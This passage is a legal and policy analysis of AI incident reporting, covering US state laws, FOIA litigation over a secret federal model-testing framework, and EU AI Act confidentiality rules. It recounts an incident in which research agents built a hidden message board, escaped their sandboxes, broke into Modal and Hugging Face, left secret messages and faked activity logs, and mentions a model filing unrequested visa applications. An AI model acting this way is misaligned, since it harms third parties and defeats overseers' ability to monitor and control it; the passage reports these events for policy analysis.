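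Only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. Illinois still exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from its Freedom of Information Act, in case officials obtain them.

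The Illinois exemptions appear to contain a drafting mistake. They cover employees' reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns how the act relates to other laws. A court might treat this as an obvious error. Until a court does so or the legislature corrects the text, employees who report a dangerous model have less certain protection from disclosure than the company that built it.

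### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of the California law. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). In many of the sandboxes, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

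On 12 May one agent left a note on the package service asking the others for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the first security incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That incident began on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the package service and shut it down. Security staff had rebuilt the service by 8 July, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its tests, and the agents had a new board running the same day.

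The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

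Stuck agents began to look for the answers elsewhere. On 9 July one took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The next day an agent collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July the agents used two previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had spread across several clusters of machines and were gathering more credentials. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, which published Pho's article. The attack did not raise their scores. Most of them already had the correct answer but wrongly assumed that the grader also checked how they had found it.

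Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI says it received its first alert on 19 July and discovered the connection on 20 July. It then notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July. California's complaint cites a different account, in which OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about its own loss of control. This discrepancy would matter under a reporting law, because the deadline depends on when the company discovered the incident.

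The two companies released the details slowly. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent report the same day, but OpenAI had restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July. They had also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded. The public has therefore learned much more about the models' behaviour than about the company's.

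Even so, these reports contain far more than answers to California's four questions would have, and a report to the state would have stayed confidential. A legal duty to report would still have helped, because it would also have applied to companies that preferred not to disclose incidents. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, which did not prove that other developers had none. Meta has since disclosed one. Reuters has also linked OpenAI to an attack on a German website in May that the company had not made public.

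### Why California did not count the attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
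2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the attack caused no death or bodily injury. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both descriptions fit the attack well. However, the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

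Of the four rules, only the one on deception requires no actual harm, and it is harder to dismiss than the others. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's conclusion that the exception for evaluations excluded the attack is doubtful, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive it. The message board also began during training, before the evaluation. Snow's conclusion therefore probably has to depend on the vague phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could reasonably have decided that a swarm of agents breaking into another company satisfied it.

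The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". On its reading, the first annual report could accurately state that California had no critical safety incidents in 2026. The report can count only what the law requires companies to report, and the law did not cover the unauthorised access that Anthropic and Meta disclosed either. If the total is zero, readers will need the law's definition of a critical safety incident beside it to interpret the figure.

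New York and Illinois will have the same gap. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four categories almost word for word. So does the Illinois act, which Pritzker signed two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In any of the three states, the developer in the invented gateway case would not have had to tell the agencies that receive these reports about the theft of 1,200 customer records.

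### Proposals to widen the law

After the attack, OpenAI's leaders called on California to strengthen SB 53. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, though unfinished. By September he was arguing that his vetoed bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI made a more cautious case for that bill, saying that California could already have been setting up mandatory audits.

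Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the problem.

In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would redefine catastrophic risk as one death or serious injury and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that Wiener supports the change. The lower threshold alone would not clearly have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which no one was killed or injured. It would mainly help through the rule on deception, because a risk of one death is much easier to show than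 a risk of 50. According to La, lawmakers also want to require companies to report when they lose control of AI agents, which would address the gap directly.

Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They say several early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years, including how officials triage incident information by urgency and importance, which companies the law should cover, and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks should be. Their advice may influence the officials who have to act on it, since one of the study's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, has moved to Anthropic.

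Triage will become harder if the definition of a reportable incident widens. AI companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the second half of 2026, and an office that received all of them would have to decide quickly which ones exposed other companies to the same flaw. The answers to the form's four questions would not be enough to decide this. The office would also need a rule for counting incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into an application on Modal, Hugging Face's servers and one of OpenAI's own research clusters within eleven days, which officials could record as one incident or three. Anthropic's 20 unfinished visa applications could count as one incident or 20. SB 53 provides no counting rule, and with so few developers reporting, the choice could change the published total more than a real improvement in safety would.

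## US freedom of information law and the unpublished federal testing framework

California, New York and Illinois exempt AI incident reports from public disclosure in the same laws that require the reports. Congress has passed no similar exemption for the federal agencies that test frontier models and hear about their failures. A federal official who wants to withhold a record of those tests or failures has to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In October 2026 the White House used four of them to withhold every record it had found about its programme for reviewing new models.

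### How a FOIA request works

Anyone can ask a federal agency for a document without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide whether to release it. A requester who shows an urgent need to inform the public can ask for faster treatment, and the agency must decide whether to grant it within ten days. If the agency refuses to release the document, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue straight away. The judge reviews the case afresh, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies.

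Agencies often miss these deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, when the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request.

In court, the requester has to argue about documents that only the government has read. The usual remedy is a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, in which the agency lists each document it is withholding, describes it without revealing its contents, and names the exemption it relies on. The judge can also read the documents in private.

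An exemption rarely allows an agency to withhold a whole document automatically. The agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so if one paragraph of a ten-page report is secret, it should black out that paragraph and release the rest. Courts presume that agencies have done this properly, but a requester can rebut the presumption. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects before they can withhold information, unless another law forbids disclosure.

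### The four exemptions

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them matter here.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, they may classify information only if they can describe the damage to national security that its release could cause. They may not classify it to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Judges seldom overrule officials about the likely damage, but they check whether officials followed the classification procedure.

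Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding the information or set particular criteria for withholding it. Any statute passed since late October 2009 must also specifically cite Exemption 3. The Department of Justice keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted and marks with an asterisk those on which courts have disagreed.

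Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments. For 45 years, courts had generally asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

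This helps AI developers a great deal, because a company that gives an agency its training compute now has to show that it keeps the figure private, rather than prove that a rival could profit from it. The company can also ask for an assurance of confidentiality before handing the figure over.

Lower courts have since limited the exemption in two ways. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the 2016 rule still requires foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release would have commercial consequences. An agency could probably still withhold a compute figure under both rulings. An account of an engineer ignoring an alarm might not count as commercial information, even if its release would hurt the company's share price.

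Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that a court would not normally make the government hand over in a lawsuit. It protects legal advice, communications with the president and close advisers, and the drafts and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. The privilege for deliberation doesn't cover the decision itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let agencies use that privilege to hide their working law, meaning the rules they actually apply. In a 2001 case about water rights, the Court held that the exemption did not cover letters to an agency from outsiders pursuing their own interests.

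### Executive Order 14409 and federal testing

The federal government's arrangements for reviewing models come mainly from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order required agencies to set up two things within 60 days.

The federal testing framework includes a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". This designation depends on a model's hacking ability, whereas the states define a "frontier model" by training compute. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

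The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, which are meant to be organisations that can use the model to protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

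The order makes government access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property protection, use and nondisclosure, but does not define any of them. The framework is supposed to fill in the details, so it should include answers to questions such as whether an official who has tested one company's model may later work for another company, and what happens to the test results after 30 days.

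A review of this kind could give the government much more information than a score. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of adversarial tests. These topics cover many of the fields that McKernon and colleagues wanted in their registry.

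The Commerce Department was testing models before the order. Its standards agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. In May 2026 the department removed details of its testing agreements from its website.

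By late June there were reports that officials had told the department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House about these reports. According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Officials can defend secret benchmarks by saying that a developer might train a model to do well on a published test. That argument seems weaker as a reason to withhold every finding, since the centre had been publishing findings until then.

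### The request and the lawsuit

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to see the details.

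On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked about the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had launched in July to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It wanted the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and how the government chose them, but not the benchmarks or the threshold. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says it was not seeking classified information.

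It also asked for expedited processing, because each new model passes through the review within weeks and the answers could soon be out of date. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. Its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions one full-time contract lawyer for FOIA work. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not respond to the request for expedited processing. The science office asked for the FOIA request to be sent another way.

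Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. Its proposed order would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over every non-exempt record, with a Vaughn index, by the end of the month. The two sides instead reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

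The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and index, which Protect Democracy has posted. The four agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. They withheld every page and said they could not reasonably separate anything for release.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
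| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index describes no record as containing the terms for GOLD EAGLE, although these were one of the four items. Such a document may not exist, or the search may have missed it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

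### Whether the exemptions fit the records

The framework is the most important record. If its classification is valid, Exemption 1 is the strongest ground for withholding it. The letter says that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A court would probably defer to that judgement, particularly for any passage that reveals the threshold.

An official described the framework as unclassified on 3 August, three days after the date on the document and four days before the FOIA request. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request has arrived, but only if they consider the document individually and the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official takes part in the decision or directs it. The court can ask who classified the framework and when,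 and how the companies that received it were cleared to read it.

The Exemption 5 claim looks weaker. The privilege for deliberation covers what comes before a decision, and a framework that the government has finished and put into use is a decision. Agencies are applying it to decide who gets early access to a model, which would weaken any reply from officials that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so cannot be working law. Outsiders also helped to write it. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. Those three companies had interests of their own, much like the outsiders in the 2001 water case.

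The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar claim about a presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive was unclassified, and the White House had circulated it well beyond the president's advisers. The AI framework has circulated even further, to private companies.

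By contrast, the government has a strong case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft predates the decision by nine days and contains discussion between a White House office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Exemption 5 is meant to protect such documents. Still, the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. If it has no final document explaining that authority, the index gives its critics evidence of that.

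The 28 messages are a mixed case. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Such lists are plainly commercial, and companies customarily keep them private. If the companies also received an assurance of privacy, the partners' names meet the *Argus Leader* test, except perhaps for any partner that has announced its own access. The government's decision to clear a partner is not information obtained from a company, but publishing it would reveal part of the list.

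National security could also justify withholding the names. An attacker with a list of the banks and hospitals that have early access to a powerful hacking model would know where to try to steal it and which similar institutions still lack it. But the records are mostly emails to private companies, and if officials sent them through ordinary email, a court may wonder why they treated the contents as unclassified at the time.

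The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. On 12 June the Commerce bureau had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Mythos 5 came back at first only for "trusted partners", and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. So the government seems to have been choosing partners before it had finished writing the rules for choosing them.

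The letter's least convincing claim is that no part of the 60 pages can be separated for release. The public executive order already gives the 30-day limit, the agencies' roles and the subjects of the confidentiality conditions, so any sentence in the framework that repeats those facts reveals nothing new. Officials could black out the partners' names in the 28 messages and leave the dates and standard wording. Protect Democracy had anticipated such a claim in its original request, which asked the agencies to state what proportion of each document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. The answer might be that only one page of the framework needs to be withheld and the other six can be released.

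### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. Congress passed the Act because companies were afraid to warn one another, or the government, about attacks. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing two kinds of information, if they share it in the way the Act requires. The first kind, a cyber threat indicator, is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw, a way of exploiting it, or the harm an attack has done. The second, a defensive measure, is a technique or device for detecting, preventing, or reducing a threat.

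When a company shares either kind with the federal government under the Act, agencies must withhold it from FOIA requesters. The Act cites Exemption 3, so it meets the formal requirement.

The Act doesn't fit these records well. It protects what companies send to the government, but the government wrote the framework. Even if companies submitted their customer lists for a cybersecurity purpose, a customer's name does not describe a threat or a way of stopping one. The government could argue that access to a defensive model is a defensive measure and that the messages reveal who has it, but that would stretch the definition a long way. The Act would fit the contents of GOLD EAGLE much better, because a company that reports an unrepaired flaw to the clearinghouse is sharing exactly the kind of information Congress meant to protect.

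The Act is also temporary. According to Protect Democracy, it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has extended it twice since then, most recently to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed a funding bill that would extend it to 11 December, but the House version did not include an extension. The Act therefore expired at the end of September unless Congress adopted the Senate's extension. The government invoked the Act on 30 October, but it could have done so even if the Act had expired, because the Act still protects information that companies shared before expiry.

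This makes little difference for the 30 withheld records, since the latest is dated 17 September. It matters more for companies deciding what to tell the government next. At the launch of GOLD EAGLE, a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

### Should the rules be as secret as the data?

The administration presents its programme as limited. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said it was creating a way for companies to share "cutting-edge cyber models" voluntarily, to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's defences. It said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. In the October letter, it added that disclosure would damage national security and expose confidential commercial information.

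There are good arguments for keeping some rules secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could stop training just below it, or teach a model to underperform on the benchmark. A foreign intelligence service that knew how officials vet trusted partners could set up a company designed to pass the vetting. The US tax authority similarly keeps its formula for choosing which returns to audit secret, even though the tax code is public.

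That comparison also shows how little needs to be secret. The tax code is public even though the audit formula is sensitive. Publishing the tasks in a cyber benchmark could help a developer cheat, but publishing an agency's response deadline or the office that hears complaints could not. The threshold argument also depends on keeping information from developers, but the largest developers are the ones who have seen the framework.

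Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their data private, while the government has no commercial rivals to protect its rules from. Officials may have an interest in discussing a rule frankly while they draft it, which Exemption 5 protects, but that interest mostly ends once they start using the rule.

Protect Democracy mainly objects that secret rules disable the usual checks. Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, courts cannot review a decision they do not know about, and a company without early access cannot find out why. The public cannot tell whether officials are favouring friendly companies. Fortune reported that smaller and open-source developers worry the framework could entrench the closed models of a few large firms. According to one report, the framework covers only closed models.

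Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Safety researchers working on the same problem complain that they still cannot find out whether the government's review checks for it. An evaluator could be duplicating a federal test, or skipping one that everyone wrongly assumes the government runs.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter in September asking for the framework, according to Semafor. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories range from Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. They accept that the government may withhold some portions, but want it to publish the standards, the requirements and the structure of the process. In *White House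 to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, ARI compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison isn't exact, because banking rules are compulsory, but depositors can know what standard a bank must meet without seeing its passwords.

In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, explaining its standards for restricting access to models. The same format could work for the framework. The public part would cover how a developer applies, how long the review takes, what the agencies may do with a model and its test results, how they protect both, and how a company can contest a decision. The annex would hold the benchmark tasks, the threshold and the vetting methods. The partners' names would stay in a separate file for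 as long as the companies could justify withholding them.

Publishing the conditions on confidentiality would also help the programme. A small developer would want to know who will see its unreleased model before handing it over, and at present the developer would have to ask a competitor to find out.

### The federal incident channel

While its lawyers were preparing the October letter, the administration was demanding openness from Anthropic. On Thursday 8 October, the company told the State Department about the 20 visa applications its model had submitted. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the government's response the next day in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that the president had announced that week. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it.

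The task force said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". It expected Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. Anthropic's report, published late that Friday, confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems involved.

The statement cited no statute and specified no penalty or other consequence for a company that stayed silent, though it mentioned a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading laboratories. A White House demand carries weight with companies that have seen one of their peers lose access to the world market in 90 minutes, but it isn't a legal duty like the one California has imposed.

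Hoefer recounts that the following week the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. A day later NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government and the tenth to share information publicly.

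It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Hoefer notes that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. This definition is much broader than the states'. The visa applications would probably qualify, and so would the Hugging Face attack, which California did not count.

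Such a broad definition could produce a much better record of what goes wrong if companies trust the people who receive the reports, but they have little reason to. In its statement, the task force offers no confidentiality and tells companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, which a company's lawyers will see as a reason to write less. Voluntary guidance cannot create a FOIA exemption, whatever it promises. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information as future work.

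For now, each report's confidentiality would depend on the general exemptions, which would protect reports of some incidents much better than others. A report on the Hugging Face attack would describe previously unknown flaws and how the agents exploited them. Those details are cyber threat indicators, so the 2015 Act would cover them if OpenAI sent the report under the Act's terms while it was in force. Exemption 4 would probably protect the passages on how OpenAI trains its agents.

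In the visa episode, by contrast, the model filled in a public form, and the State Department said that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems. There was no flaw to describe, so the 2015 Act has little to protect. Anthropic's instructions to the model might qualify under Exemption 4 as private commercial information, but the dates, the number of applications and how many months it took to notice them probably would not. Officials could classify a report only by showing that its release would damage national security, which would be hard because the State Department has already confirmed the story to the press.

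The exemptions would therefore mostly protect technical details and leave the embarrassing facts open to requesters. That result is reasonable for the public and close to the grading in the invented gateway case. A company worried about lawsuits would rather have the embarrassing facts protected, and Michael cannot arrange that by himself. He can, however, give each company a written assurance of privacy before it reports, which would strengthen its claim under *Argus Leader* for any commercial information in the report.

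## Public and closed parts of the European and Chinese registers

The European Union's AI Act entitles officials to much of the information that the US government has to ask developers to volunteer, and requires them to keep it confidential. But unlike US law, the EU's access-to-documents rules require officials to release some commercially sensitive information if the public interest in seeing it is strong enough. China has required companies to file details of their algorithms since 2022, and publishes a short entry from each filing.

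### Three channels to the European authorities

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

| Record | Who submits it | Who reads it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and Model Report | Developers of general-purpose models | AI Office; national authorities can also request the documentation | A summary of the training data, and sometimes a summary of the Model Report |
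| Serious-incident report | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models; providers of high-risk systems | AI Office or national authorities | Nothing, unless officials choose to publish |
| Database entry | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Anyone, except for police, migration and border systems | Most of the entry |

The documentation covers a model's architecture, size, training data and computing use. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a tiered system in which regulators can see the documentation, companies that build on the model get what they need to comply with the law, and everyone else gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Margoni and King think the Commission's template for that summary leaves too many choices to developers and makes it hard to identify particular datasets.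 A novelist might learn that a developer licensed collections of books without learning whose they were.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under the Code of Practice, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases such a model, although it can sometimes send an interim version first. The report describes the model and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also includes outside evaluators' reports, or an explanation of why there are none. For each relevant test, the developer must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge the results for themselves.

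The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The developer makes the first judgement about what the public needs, as in the two-version report that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

The Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act but can choose how, so the AI Office may end up with files that are hard to compare.

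### Incident reports

In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In the EU, a developer whose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office promptly about any serious incident.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the five-day and 15-day deadlines. The developer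 in the invented gateway case would probably have had five days to report the incident, whereas the three US state laws would not have required a report.

A developer must also describe the chain of events and the likely cause, update its first report while the problem continues, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is a much weaker protection than a limit on how reports may be used, because the AI Office could still open an investigation based on a report's contents.

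Providers of high-risk systems report incidents to national authorities under a separate article. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says these reports should give the authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable. Closed reports can give officials early warning, but holding providers accountable to anyone else requires publishing some information. The Act does not require an annual count of either kind of incident, and the EU does not promise an annual summary like California's, which may itself contain little detail.

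### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the Act sets the confidentiality rules for all these records. It has applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that the rules exist to help authorities cooperate, and does not mention encouraging companies to be candid.

The first paragraph of the European Union's *Article 78* binds the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect:

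- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive sets exceptions to the protection for trade secrets. They allow disclosure to exercise freedom of expression, reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, or protect another legitimate interest recognised by law. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies could still frustrate the Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic functions of a system are proprietary.

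Margoni and King argue that an authority should decide, after the company has justified its claim. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the company that ran the check would not explain how it worked. In 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the company could not withhold the information from a regulator or court by calling it a trade secret. The regulator or court would then weigh the customer's interests against the company's. The AI Office is well placed to do the same with Model Reports, since it already has the full text.

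The second paragraph allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

Deleting the reports reduces what a thief could steal but makes later checking harder. If the AI Office published a total for 2027 and deleted the underlying reports in 2028, an auditor who doubted the total in 2029 would have to rely on the developers' copies, which the Code requires them to keep for at least five years. The AI Office could avoid this problem by treating the verification of its own statistics as one of its purposes for collecting reports.

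The third paragraph covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with one another or with the Commission. Before disclosing the information, the recipient must consult the authority that supplied it. The recipient must also consult the police or border authorities if they use the system and disclosure would jeopardise security. The paragraph requires only consultation, so on its face it gives none of these authorities a veto. The exchange excludes sensitive operational data from the police and border authorities.

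The last two paragraphs still allow authorities to exchange information, issue warnings and assist criminal investigations. Authorities can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

### Requests under Regulation 1049/2001

Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". For documents the Commission holds, that law includes Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to request them. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. A requester can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court. Requests to a national authority fall under that country's law.

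Neither regulation expressly overrides the other. In similar conflicts, such as those over the Commission's cartel files, the Court of Justice has tried to apply both laws consistently. The outcome will depend largely on which of the access regulation's exceptions applies.

The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations or someone's privacy, however useful the document would be to the public. It must normally also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, but it must release the document if there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

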